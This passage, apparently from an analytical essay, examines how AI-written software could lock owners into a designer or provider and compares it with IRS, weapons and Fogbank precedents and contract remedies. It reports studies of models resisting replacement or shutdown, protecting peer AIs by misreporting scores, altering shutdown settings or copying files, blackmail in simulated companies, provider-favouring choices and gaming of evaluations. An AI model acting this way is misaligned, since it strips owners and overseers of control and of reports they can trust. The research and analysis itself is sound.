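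A locked-in owner also has to put up with more faults. Suppose the provider lowers its price to $80,000, the same as the rival's, but its mistakes cost the utility money. With a switching cost of $150,000 and a five-year plan, the utility will bear up to $30,000 a year in extra losses before leaving is worthwhile. After the ten changes, it will bear $40,000. In general, the utility stays as long as

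(extra price + extra losses from faults) × years ≤ switching cost,

so a provider that uses all its leverage to raise prices has none left to cover for poor work. Shleifer and Vishny's model has a similar allowance for poor performance, since a lenient board keeps a manager whose results fall somewhat below what a replacement would achieve.

Lock-in can also make faults more common. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a customer that monitors an AI system because evidence of harm helps it obtain compensation or credibly threaten to leave. A switching cost of s divides the value of that evidence by 1 + s. The customer therefore monitors less, and the vendor faces fewer penalties and spends less on preventing harm. In a worked example with invented numbers, the probability of harm rises from 0.27 when s is 1 to 0.37 when s is 9.

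The most important reward for the AI designer may be greater freedom in later designs. Shleifer and Vishny count a manager's pet projects as part of the manager's pay when the board knows they are wasteful but allows them anyway. Similarly, a utility that can't afford to replace its designer has little power to reject an odd structure, and may accept it to get the new pump working. Unlike paying a higher price, accepting the structure makes the designer even more expensive to replace, so the utility has less bargaining power when it needs the next change.

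The analogy is weakest where the model holds the replacement's ability fixed. Improvements in rival AI systems may reduce the switching cost faster than new changes increase it.

### Which remedies carry over

Shleifer and Vishny's main remedy is to ration investment. Many firms give their divisions fixed budgets, or require new projects to return more than the cost of capital. This blocks some good projects, but it slows entrenchment and gives the owners time to see how a manager performs. The utility could do the same by counting each change's effect on the switching cost as part of its price. A change quoted at $6,000 that adds $5,000 to the switching cost would then have to be worth at least $11,000. The utility should get the second figure from someone other than the provider, which it could do by asking a rival each year what it would charge to take over.

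Another remedy is to appoint managers who share the owners' aims. Similarly, an owner can inspect AI designers' earlier work and choose one that writes conventional code, but this protects the owner only until the provider replaces the model with a version that writes code differently.

The third remedy is to give managers generous severance pay or protection from dismissal, so that they have less need to entrench themselves. An AI system can't receive severance pay, but the provider could receive a fee after a successor successfully takes over. The fee would change the provider's incentives, but it would affect the design only if the provider trained or instructed the designer accordingly. Protecting the provider from replacement for many years would lock the owner in by contract.

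Klein and colleagues prefer to solve hold-up through common ownership, so that nobody can threaten to take the press away. An owner that runs its own copy of the designer comes close to this. But Klein and colleagues also observe that ownership gives little protection if only one employee knows how to maintain the asset. Even with its own copy, the utility would still depend on a single model to understand its software.

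A contract that fixes all maintenance prices before acceptance removes much of the provider's leverage over price, but it can't list every future change and does nothing about faults. Burnat and Davidson recommend making it easier to switch vendors and giving independent auditors access. In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.27 with easier switching alone and zero with both measures.

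A more direct option, which Williamson mentions in a footnote, is to give up some performance and redesign the product to be less specific. Suppose a conventional pump controller would use $6,000 more electricity a year but reduce the switching cost by $60,000. Spread over five years, that reduction would lower the most the provider could charge by $12,000 a year. If the utility expects the provider to charge as much as it can, the conventional controller would be cheaper.

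## Whether designers become hard to replace by accident or on purpose

The managers in Shleifer and Vishny's model make themselves expensive to replace because they want to keep their jobs. An AI designer can become just as expensive to replace without any such aim. It may have been trained without regard for the next maintainer, or its provider may profit from the owner's dependence. The AI system itself may also act to stay in use. The utility would need a different remedy in each case, even though its pump code could look the same.

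### Training that rewards passing tests

Developers train coding agents partly through reinforcement learning. An agent attempts many tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earned a high reward more likely. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) reports that methods for generating code from a description share the basic approach of rewarding code that works. Some add other signals, such as similarity to a reference solution. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes a common set-up in which the reward depends only on whether the code passes the tests.

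If the reward depends only on passing tests, two programs that pass earn the same reward, even if one is much harder to change. Suppose an agent's pump controllers pass 80 percent of the time when it writes them as named states, and 82 percent of the time when it packs the logic into one large number. Training will push the agent towards whichever style passes more often, in this case the large number, although nobody chose that style. The agent earns nothing extra in either style for adding a sentence that explains why the controller pauses for 47 seconds.

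This incentive explains why a designer might neglect the next maintainer, but not why the designer would find the result easier to maintain than a rival would. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) catalogues coding agents' failures, including needlessly dense logic that evades verification tools and redundant code that nothing calls. Neither is likely to help the agent in its next session. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) concludes from a controlled comparison that the principles that make code easier for people to maintain appear to help agents too. So rewarding only test results probably leads mostly to ordinary technical debt, which hinders the designer too. The exception is a habit like the large number, which the agent may read easily because it learned the habit in training.

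Developers have begun to reward AI models for the quality of their code as well as for whether it passes. The method in *Groupwise Agentic Grading* compares the successful attempts at a task and shifts credit towards those that follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary complexity. If four attempts pass, each might normally receive a credit of 1. The method keeps the total at 4 but could divide it as 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The paper reports that two MiMo models trained this way had higher pass rates late in training, with fewer steps and less text. These gains suggest that cleaner code need not reduce performance, but they don't show whether a successor would find the code easier to change. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also reports that better reward signals improved coding models, but warns that designing the signals involves difficult trade-offs.

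Pan and colleagues recommend that benchmarks also let agents build on their own earlier code. Training an agent this way would reward it for writing code that it can extend, possibly in a style that only it reads easily. To reward code that outsiders can maintain, developers would need to have a different model or a person make the next change.

### Models that favour their provider's services

AI providers have a commercial reason to welcome dependence. The newsletter article *The Quiet Bundling* points out that AI companies could create lock-in by having their coding agents favour the company's own AI products. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of such favouritism in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* They built VIBench, a set of 20 programming scenarios in which a program needs an outside service, such as file storage, translation or messaging. In each scenario,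 the model can choose among suitable services from several companies.

The study tested ten models with ties to Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba. It counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's because the two companies are partners. Three control models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had no known tie to any of the service providers.

The controls are necessary because a model may choose Google's messaging service simply because it is popular. In one scenario, every model except Amazon's used it. The measure therefore subtracts the control models' choices:

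bias = share of the model's programs that use its own provider − share of the control models' programs that use that provider.

If a Google model uses Google's service in 90 percent of its programs for a scenario, and the controls use it in 70 percent of theirs, the bias is the difference, 20 percentage points. A program that uses two providers counts as half a choice for each. The final figure is the average bias over all scenarios.

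The models first wrote 15,600 programs in response to single requests. Six of the ten models with provider ties showed a statistically significant bias towards their own provider. In a second experiment, models worked as agents and built ten-file projects in 2,000 runs. All seven models with provider ties favoured their own provider, and in six of them the bias was significantly larger than for single requests.

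| Model | Provider | Bias, single requests | Bias, multi-step work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 points | +30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 points | +18.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | below zero | +16.3 points |

Each ten-file project also contained four files with unrelated tasks. In the messaging project, for example, these files summarised text, checked it for unsafe content, translated it and stored documents. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had chosen a Google service in the first file, Google services made up 90.3 percent of its choices in the unrelated files. Catal and colleagues see this as a possible path to lock-in.

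That percentage does not isolate the effect of the first choice, because a model that strongly prefers Google might use Google in the later files anyway. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus gives better evidence of persistence. It began with an Alibaba service in only 4.5 percent of runs, but in those runs Alibaba's share of the later files was 77.8 percent. The persistence could still be innocent, since human engineers often stay with one supplier to avoid managing several accounts.

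VIBench shows that the bias exists but not what causes it. Google's models may have been trained on more of Google's documentation, and the controls cannot correct for that. A company could also have trained the bias into its models deliberately, and the resulting programs would look the same. Catal and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of intent. Establishing intent would require evidence from inside the company, such as training records or instructions.

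In multi-step work, showing the models a list of alternatives cut Nova Pro's bias from 51.0 to 10.6 points but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6. An owner who cares which services their software uses should therefore name them in the request.

This kind of dependence also differs from the utility's problem with its pump logic, because an outside firm can easily read a program that calls Google's storage service and may be able to replace the service without the original designer's help. VIBench does not measure whether models write code that only their provider's models can maintain, and no published evidence appears to show a provider training models to do so. A provider may not need to, because if such code arises by accident and brings in maintenance revenue, the provider has less reason to spend money fixing it. Competition gives providers a reason to fix it, since customers who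 review an agent's code before accepting it can reject code they can't follow.

### Why an AI system might act to stay in use

The argument that an AI system could aim to be hard to replace starts from the idea of an instrumental goal, a goal that helps achieve many others. A system with almost any lasting aim can usually do more for it while running, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down or replaced. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) traces the idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who in 2008 described self-protection as a drive of goal-directed systems, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed it in 2012.

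An AI system could quietly protect itself by designing something that only it can maintain, because it would not have to disobey an order or disable an off switch.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano explains in *What failure looks like* why training might not remove a system that seeks influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and such a system performs well because doing so gets it deployed. Christiano expects these systems to gain influence at first mostly by being useful and looking harmless.

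Christiano does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. They could be common, because many different goals would lead a system to do so. But training changes a model gradually, and may give it roughly the intended goals before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

The argument needs an extra step for software design, because the benefit of an unreadable pump controller arrives years later, when the session that wrote it has ended and the provider may have retired the model. The designer would gain only if its aims extended to later sessions, or to later models it regarded as continuing its work. It would also need some reason to expect those models could read the code more easily than a rival could.

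*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if no AI system sought power. States and economies have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation, and AI could remove that need. The paper also suggests that AI systems may favour cultural material that they can easily understand and pass on. Similarly, if agents do nearly all code maintenance, a style that suits them could spread because few people have to read the code. Owners would then become dependent through neglect and commercial pressure, without the designer planning it.

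### Experiments on models facing replacement

The experiment closest to the utility's position tests the advice models give about their own replacement. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models 1,000 invented choices between a system in use and a slightly better candidate. Each model judged every choice twice with identical performance figures, first in the role of the system in use and then in the role of the candidate.

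A model can reasonably recommend keeping the old system if the improvement is too small to justify switching, but it should then give the same advice whether it plays the old system or the candidate replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of choices in which the model recommends keeping the old system when it plays that system, but recommends the candidate when it plays the candidate.

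The rate ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and was above 40 percent for 13 of the 23 models. It was 61.3 percent for GPT-5.2 and 20.3 percent for GPT-5.1, so the behaviour doesn't change steadily from one version to the next. When playing the system in use, biased models often invented switching costs and operational risks that the prompt had not mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs as negligible when playing the candidate.

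As a check, Migliarini and colleagues asked models to compare the two systems as neutral outsiders. These neutral judges often kept the old system when the gap was small, so some reluctance to switch is sensible. As the gap grew, they chose the candidate more often, while models playing the old system resisted longer. The bias persisted even in a variant where the old system was a known security risk.

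The models may have been playing a part, since the prompt assigns a role and asks for a decision from within it. Migliarini and colleagues accept that the scenarios are stylised and that the rate doesn't reveal motives. An explicit instruction to accept replacement cut one Qwen model's rate from 76.6 to 32.1 percent, a large drop that didn't eliminate the bias.

In a further test, models answered under their real names, using published performance figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89 percent of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 percent of the time, although the Claude model had the stronger results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to accept nearly any replacement, including models with lower scores. Whatever the cause, the utility should not ask its designer whether switching to a rival is worthwhile.

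Other experiments test actions rather than advice. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a series of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. After two problems, the model learned that requesting the next one would shut down its machine. The researchers counted anything other than an immediate request as non-compliance, including harmless actions such as looking at files.

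| What the instructions said about shutdown | Immediate compliance |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Complying takes priority, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully under the clearer instructions. Google DeepMind concludes that the model was mostly trying to complete its task, and that the experiment gives little evidence of a wish to survive. The artificial setting may also have affected the results. In 89 percent of the runs where the model had advance warning and still failed to comply at once, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

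One commenter replied that this explanation does not remove the main concern. A model that avoids shutdown so that it can finish its task is reasoning exactly as the theory predicts, and nobody can write instructions for every situation. Palisade's clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

Potter and colleagues report stronger effects in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which studies whether models protect other AI systems. They told each model about its past dealings with another AI system, then gave it a task that could lead to that system's shutdown. All eight models sometimes protected the other system without being told to, for instance by misreporting its performance, changing a shutdown setting or copying its files to another server. The highest rate of such behavior was 99 percent.

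*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the results in most scenarios but not their size. Figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job, the models protected the human about as much. Loyalty among AI systems is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the replication did not establish the cause.

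A model's behaviour when its own shutdown is at stake also depends heavily on context. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found self-preserving behaviour in 1 percent of GPT-4o's runs and 2 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's when the decision concerned only the model's own shutdown. When the context included another AI system, the rates rose to 43 and 83 percent. It is therefore risky to predict from a single set-up how a model will behave on a real project.

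There is less evidence from ordinary use. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched 180,000 records of people using AI systems. It found 698 cases, about 0.4 percent, in which a system acted against the user's intentions or behaved deceptively or covertly. These cases include many kinds of misbehaviour besides attempts to avoid replacement. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, some models blackmailed officials in simulated companies, but Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour from Claude in real deployments.

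No published study appears to have observed a model making a design harder for others to maintain in order to keep itself in use. In the experiments, models gave biased advice, falsified scores and interfered with shutdown, which makes the idea worth testing but is not evidence that any AI system has written unreadable code for this reason. A direct test could give a model the same design task twice, telling it in only one of the runs that another model may take over afterwards, and then compare what a successor needs to maintain each version.

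### Why the origin matters for the remedy

If poor maintainability is a by-product of training, measuring it solves most of the problem. Developers can have an outsider attempt the next change to a design and include the result in the designer's training reward. The designer has no reason to resist this, so the remaining difficulty is choosing test changes that resemble the ones owners will need.

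When the provider benefits from its designer being hard to replace, developers could use the same training, but the provider decides whether to pay for it. Owners then have to change what the provider earns, for example by refusing to buy designs that others can't maintain. They can also specify services in advance and have an independent reviewer check the designer's choices.

Christiano warns that a designer that acted to stay in use would game whatever standard people applied. It might write clear code where the owner is likely to look and leave the rest hard to follow. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a milder problem: AI systems that aim only to score well, and so do good work only where others can easily verify it. Such a designer might not care whether the utility replaced it, but it could still leave behind a poor design that passes inspection.

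Some signs suggest that models already respond to being tested. In the experiment by Migliarini and colleagues, a Qwen model that reasons before answering had a self-preservation rate of 33 percent, which fell to 20 percent when it was told "This is an evaluation". The rate without that statement varied so much between runs that the drop could be chance. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for deception, gaming of evaluations and related behaviour, and found it in 14 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model. Newer generations showed much less of it. They may be better behaved, but Kumarage and colleagues suggest that they may also be better at recognising tests.

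Migliarini and colleagues therefore warn developers not to train models to lower their self-preservation rate, since this could hide the behaviour without removing its cause. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes addressing the cause by fine-tuning models to be indifferent to their own ending. It predicts that such models would neither resist shutdown nor invent reasons to keep themselves in use.

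Maintainability is easier to measure accurately than a model's motives. If a designer games a maintainability test by writing code that outsiders really can change with little effort, the owner still gets what it wanted. Gaming does harm only where the test doesn't cover the design, so an owner that suspects the designer's aims needs to test it with changes the designer can't predict.

Researchers could check how well such a test works by deliberately giving a designer a hidden aim. Similar work already exists for conversation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models to argue against their own replacement by citing accumulated context and unfinished work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests methods of detecting hidden behaviour on a similar habit, in which a model cites transition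 risks and sunk costs. For software, researchers could train a model to write code that passes all its tests but that only the model can easily change. If an acceptance test failed to catch that model, owners could not rely on the test to catch a model whose aims were unknown.

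## Legacy systems and single-vendor equipment

AI-written systems are too new for anyone to know how their owners will manage over several decades, but older technology has a longer record. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, has described several working systems that the government could not repair, replace or reproduce at a reasonable cost. The knowledge needed for some old tax software still existed but was expensive to use. Manufacturers held the knowledge needed for many weapons, and almost everyone who knew how to make one warhead material was gone.

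### Tax software that few programmers can read

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, a system about 60 years old. Its original code is in COBOL and assembly language, which fewer and fewer programmers know well. The IRS has all the code, and no outside firm is withholding anything, but replacing it has been extremely slow.

The IRS abandoned its first replacement project in 2009, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*. GAO's *Information Technology*, an audit of the agency's plans, reports that the IRS later suspended two initiatives essential to another attempt and moved their staff to other work. By 2024 the agency had converted the old code into Java, a widely used modern language, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing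 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024).

Even then, the IRS could not switch over right away, because the master file connects to hundreds of other applications and has to keep working through every tax season. After months of testing, the agency postponed the switch from early 2025 to that summer. Government Executive (2024) cites an inspector's estimate that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million. The agency was still working on the replacement in April 2026, when an employee told Government Executive (2026) that staff did not yet have the right AI tools for it.

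Other agencies have similar trouble. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) reviewed 69 ageing federal systems and identified the 11 most in need of replacement. These were 23 to 60 years old, and eight used outdated programming languages. A 2019 list had ten such systems, which together cost about $337 million a year to run, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2023). By February 2025, agencies had replaced three of them.

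An outside firm would have much the same difficulty with pump logic packed into one large number. The code fully specifies what the program does, but few people can work it out, and they need a long time. The owner then has to risk switching over.

### Weapons that only the manufacturer can repair

A weapon's manufacturer usually understands it well, but the armed forces may lack the drawings and instructions they need for repairs, or the right to share them. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) covers five programmes: the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker armoured vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. All five depended on a single supplier for some of their maintenance. GAO chose programmes with known data problems, so this sample doesn't show how common the dependence is. A Department of Defense survey of more than 200 programmes is a better guide.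 Half of the respondents reported gaps in data or rights that hindered competition or in-house repair.

The gaps affect even simple jobs. When a hydraulic motor broke in a crane on a Littoral Combat Ship, the Navy hired a ship-repair company to replace it. The company would not finish the work unless the manufacturer was present. Arranging that took two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick. F/A-18 maintainers have tried for over a decade to buy the rights to some radio-frequency cables, and now take the cables from grounded aircraft. They considered reverse engineering, but it would have cost too much.

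The Army tried several times to buy full rights to the data on the basic Stryker vehicle and failed. In 2024 it awarded the manufacturer, without competition, a five-year technical support contract worth about $534 million. The Army would have spent some of that money on support anyway, and no one has published an estimate of what a rival would have charged.

The F-35 is the most expensive example and the hardest to interpret. Its maintainers lack the technical data to repair serious corrosion without the contractor's help, and there are too few contractor staff to meet the need. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time in which US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in 2021 to 44 percent in 2025. Missing data caused only part of this decline. Scarce spare parts, slow depots and new aircraft that arrived without working software also contributed.

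In 2025, the F-35 programme office began a recovery plan that needs about $13.7 billion more than the services had intended to spend by 2031. The plan addresses every problem GAO had identified except access to technical data. GAO first recommended a strategy for acquiring that data in 2014, and the programme released one in July 2025. Meanwhile, many projects that would have let the military do more of its own repairs never started, often because the data cost too much or negotiations took too long.

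In 2021, the programme also let the contractor earn part of an incentive fee if the Navy's F-35Cs could perform all their missions just 7 percent of the time, although the Navy required 75 percent. GAO does not attribute these low thresholds to missing data, but an owner that cannot switch contractors has little power to insist on higher ones.

### A material the US had to learn to make again

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that submarines carry. The United States made it in the 1980s and later dismantled the factory. When the National Nuclear Security Administration began refurbishing the warheads in 2000, it needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of the manufacturing process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

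NNSA recognised the danger and sensibly planned to build a new factory early, practise in a surviving pilot plant, and consider a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, and the agency cut the pilot work short to pay for other projects. It also dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

In March 2007, the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late. The overrun came to $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby.

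The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises an explanation that the Los Alamos weapons laboratory published in 2009. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and built a modern facility, and the new Fogbank was purer than the old. But the warhead needed an impurity found in the old material, so NNSA had to change the process to put it back. Evidently, the original makers either did not know that the impurity mattered or did not think to write it down.

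NNSA delivered the last refurbished W76 in 2018. In a statement reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the original. A factory can also close without such a loss. The Rocky Flats plant, which made plutonium parts for warheads, documented all its processes, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still uses those records.

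### Which case an AI designer resembles

The water utility could face all three situations in turn. When it accepts the pump software, it has every line of code, like the IRS, and its main difficulty is the cost of understanding it. If the provider keeps the session logs and still runs the designer, the utility is in the Army's position with the Stryker, because the provider has what the utility needs and can charge for it. If the provider then deletes the logs and retires the model, the utility is in NNSA's position.

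The weapons are the closest precedent for dependence on the designer, because they are the only case in which somebody gains leverage. The IRS can hire anyone who reads assembly language, and nobody could overcharge NNSA for knowledge that no longer existed. Once the model and the logs are gone, Fogbank becomes the better comparison. The utility can lose the knowledge it needs much faster than NNSA did, because a provider can retire a model in a single day, while Fogbank's makers left over a decade or more.

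### Technical data packages and data rights

Cases like these led buyers to demand more than a working product. The most developed contract term is the technical data package, a set of drawings, models and specifications that defines an item. According to GAO, the Department of Defense recognises three levels. A conceptual package only sketches the idea. A developmental package is enough to build prototypes, and to support limited production by the original designer or with its help. A product package should let any competent manufacturer duplicate the item without further design work or help from the original designer.

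The buyer also needs data rights, which determine how it may use the package and whether it may give the package to the supplier's competitors. The US government has unlimited rights to anything it paid for entirely, and narrower rights to what a contractor developed with its own money. It also has unlimited rights, regardless of who paid, to data on an item's form, fit and function and to data needed for operation, maintenance, installation and training.

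That seems to cover repairs, but the law excludes "detailed manufacturing or process data". Officials told GAO that maintenance often requires such data, so contractors and the military disagree about what the government may have. GAO has asked Congress to clarify the rule.

Programme staff are supposed to check the data when it arrives, but there is too much of it. One contract to fit a new gun to the Stryker produced at least 1,274 items, and officials were unsure whether the programme had reviewed everything it received. On the F/A-18, two people check 5 percent of each delivery and send the whole delivery back if they find an error. They have rejected 80 percent of deliveries because the contractor had wrongly marked documents as restricted.

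Sampling like this catches common errors but misses rare ones. If two of the 200 drawings in a delivery are faulty, checking ten at random has only about a one-in-ten chance of finding either. Maintainers then discover the fault when they need that drawing, and a correction can take months or years. Data also goes out of date. The F-35 programme receives static copies, so it pays for access to the contractor's systems to see the current version.

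Some owners forget which rights they have bought. The Air Force built a tool to search old contracts, and the F-15 programme learned from it that the government already had full rights to a troublesome part. By February 2025 the programmes the tool was meant to help could no longer use it, because no single programme wanted to pay for something that benefited them all.

The Stryker shows how much it matters when a buyer seeks data rights. When the Army chose a company to fit the new gun, it gave higher ratings to bidders that offered more data rights, and it obtained a complete data package for the gun and its connection to the vehicle. It tried to buy the rights for the basic vehicle only after it had come to depend on the manufacturer, and it failed.

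The utility could similarly ask for a product-level package while several AI providers are still competing for the work. The package would need to include the code, the build instructions, the simulation behind the pump table and the reasons for the main design choices, and the utility would need permission to pass all of it to a rival. The standard of needing no help from the original designer suits AI-written software well, but an owner can only tell whether a package meets it by having an outsider try to use it.

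### Open interfaces between modules

A buyer can avoid some of this paperwork by making parts replaceable. The supplier gives the buyer a specification of how each module connects to the others, including the signals, units and timing. Another company can then build a substitute without knowing what is inside the original. US law requires the support plans for major weapons to cover such modular designs.

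An open interface does not help anyone repair the component behind it. On the Littoral Combat Ship, for example, the engine manufacturers hold the rights to the spare parts, special tools and technical data. The Navy could in principle replace an engine with another make, but it can't maintain the one it has.

Engineers can review the specification at delivery, but connecting a module from a different supplier is a more convincing check. A buyer that waits until the first module needs replacing may find out too late that the specification is incomplete. In the utility's software, the specification might state that the scheduling module receives reservoir levels and returns a list of pumps to run. Suppose the pump controller also relies on the schedule never starting two large pumps at once. The original schedule happens to meet this condition, so nobody has written it down. A different supplier's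 schedule could follow the specification and still overload the power supply.

Coding agents add another risk, because an agent can edit both sides of an interface in the same session. It might add an alarm by having one module read another's internal data, if that is the quickest way. The tests may all pass even though the modules are no longer separable. An owner that paid for open interfaces therefore has to check them after every change.

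### Source code held by a third party

Companies that buy software without its source code often ask the vendor to deposit the code with a neutral firm, an arrangement called escrow. The firm releases the code to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Escrow firms also sell checks on the deposit. Their names vary, but the usual levels are roughly these:

1. The firm confirms that the expected files are present and readable.
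2. It builds the program from the deposit, following the vendor's instructions.
3. It compares the result with the program that the customer actually runs.
4. It installs the result and tests that it works.

A deposit that passes only the first check may still lack a code library or password needed to build the program. Even the fourth check shows only that a stranger can rebuild the program, not that they can change it. The deposit will also become outdated if the vendor doesn't update it with each release.

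The release conditions are another weakness. A vendor that triples its maintenance price is neither bankrupt nor withdrawing support, so the customer would normally get nothing. When the conditions seem to be met, the vendor can still dispute it while the customer waits.

The utility already has its source code, so an ordinary deposit would add little. It would gain more from a deposit of the session logs, the instructions that the provider gave the agent, and the simulation. It could ask for a deposit of the model too, but the model is probably the provider's most valuable asset, and running a large one takes expensive hardware. The utility could more realistically ask the provider to keep the model version available for an agreed period.

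### Exit plans

An exit plan sets out what happens when a contract ends. It lists the data and documents that the supplier will transfer, the help it will give its successor, how long the old service will run alongside the new one, and who pays. Often the plan is not tested until the exit, when the outgoing supplier has the least reason to help. An owner can find problems sooner by rehearsing the exit, for example by having another firm restore the system from the handover material alone.

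GAO's review of the 11 legacy systems suggests that owners often neglect this kind of planning. The auditors looked for plans with milestones, a description of the work, and a decision about what to do with the old system. Three of the 11 systems had complete plans, and two had no plan at all. Replacement work had already begun on seven of the eight systems without a complete plan. These plans are for replacing a system rather than a supplier, but many of the tasks are the same.

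According to CGI's *Modernizing federal enterprise* (2026), members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Legacy IT Reduction Act on 21 April 2026. The bill would require federal agencies to list all their legacy systems and draw up five-year plans to modernise or retire them.

For AI-written software, the plan also has to allow for the AI designer being retired before the contract ends. If a provider promises three months of help but retires the model in the first month, its newer model may have no more information about the software than the successor does.

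### Current rules on AI purchases and repair

The main US federal guidance is the White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It tells agencies to pay attention to data portability and long-term interoperability to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". It also recommends contract terms on transferring knowledge and moving data and models. JD Supra notes that M-25-22 exempts national security uses, and that a companion memorandum, M-25-21, says agencies should keep the ability to reuse and share AI code and models where the law allows.

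M-25-22 was still the reference guidance in July 2026, when an OECD analyst updated the entry *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026). A December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, adds conditions on the political neutrality of language models but does not cover maintenance. The guidance binds only federal agencies, so a city's water utility would have to write similar terms into its own contract.

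The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, goes further by giving customers of cloud and other online computing services a legal right to switch providers. The provider can require at most two months' notice, and then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay on technical grounds. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. The provider may charge only its direct costs for the switch, and from 12 January 2027 it may charge nothing.

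The Act covers the data a customer puts into the service, the data that comes out, and the data that the customer's use generates. An AI designer that works online would probably count as such a service, so the right should cover most of a session log. The right excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property, and therefore the model. Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from the ban on charges, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed looser switching rules for customised services under older contracts. A successor would still have to spend just as much on learning the code, which made up much of the switching cost in the utility's case.

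The military's right to repair remained unsettled in the autumn of 2026. Congress had dropped it from the defence bill for fiscal 2026. On 4 June 2026, the House Armed Services Committee approved a fiscal 2027 bill with an amendment that would guarantee the military access to critical technical data for repairs (Ripon Advance, *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In July, the Marine Corps' second-in-command wrote that contractors' restrictions on repair data were causing "significant" issues (Roll Call, *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues*, 2026).

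In late October, *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) still described a contentious choice for lawmakers between the military's need for data and manufacturers' fear of losing revenue and control of their intellectual property. A right to obtain repair data would help with designs like the Stryker's, where the data exists, but not with an AI-written design if nobody had recorded the reasons behind it.

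### Where the precedent breaks down

If any of these contract terms fails, some people usually still know how the product works. A rival can hire a manufacturer's former engineers, and a court can make them testify. NNSA had lost almost all of its Fogbank experts, but it still had a few, along with a pilot plant and old warheads that contained the original material.

Nobody can hire or question a deleted session. A court can order a provider to produce its logs, but only if the provider has kept them. A provider may keep a retired model's files without letting customers use them. If the model still runs, the utility can ask it about the 47-second pause, but without the log its answer can only be a guess based on the code.

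In other ways, an AI designer is easier to replace than a weapons manufacturer. While the model is on sale, a rival maintenance firm may be able to rent the same model that wrote the software, whereas an F-35 engineer works for one employer at a time. The utility would then no longer need the provider's maintenance contract, but it would still depend on the provider for access to the model. Losing the model may also matter less than losing the log. In the handover experiment by KC and Budathoki, Devstral had about as much difficulty resuming its own unfinished work from the files alone as it had resuming other models' work.

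The log also takes much less work to produce than the records of human engineers. Fogbank's makers would have had to stop and write down each step, while a coding agent's session leaves a transcript with almost no extra work. The utility could withhold its final payment until it receives the complete logs along with the code. The logs would include the engineer's remark about the weak water main, but they would omit any reason that never came up in the session, just as the Fogbank records contained no warning about the impurity.

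## Whether other AI systems can take over the design

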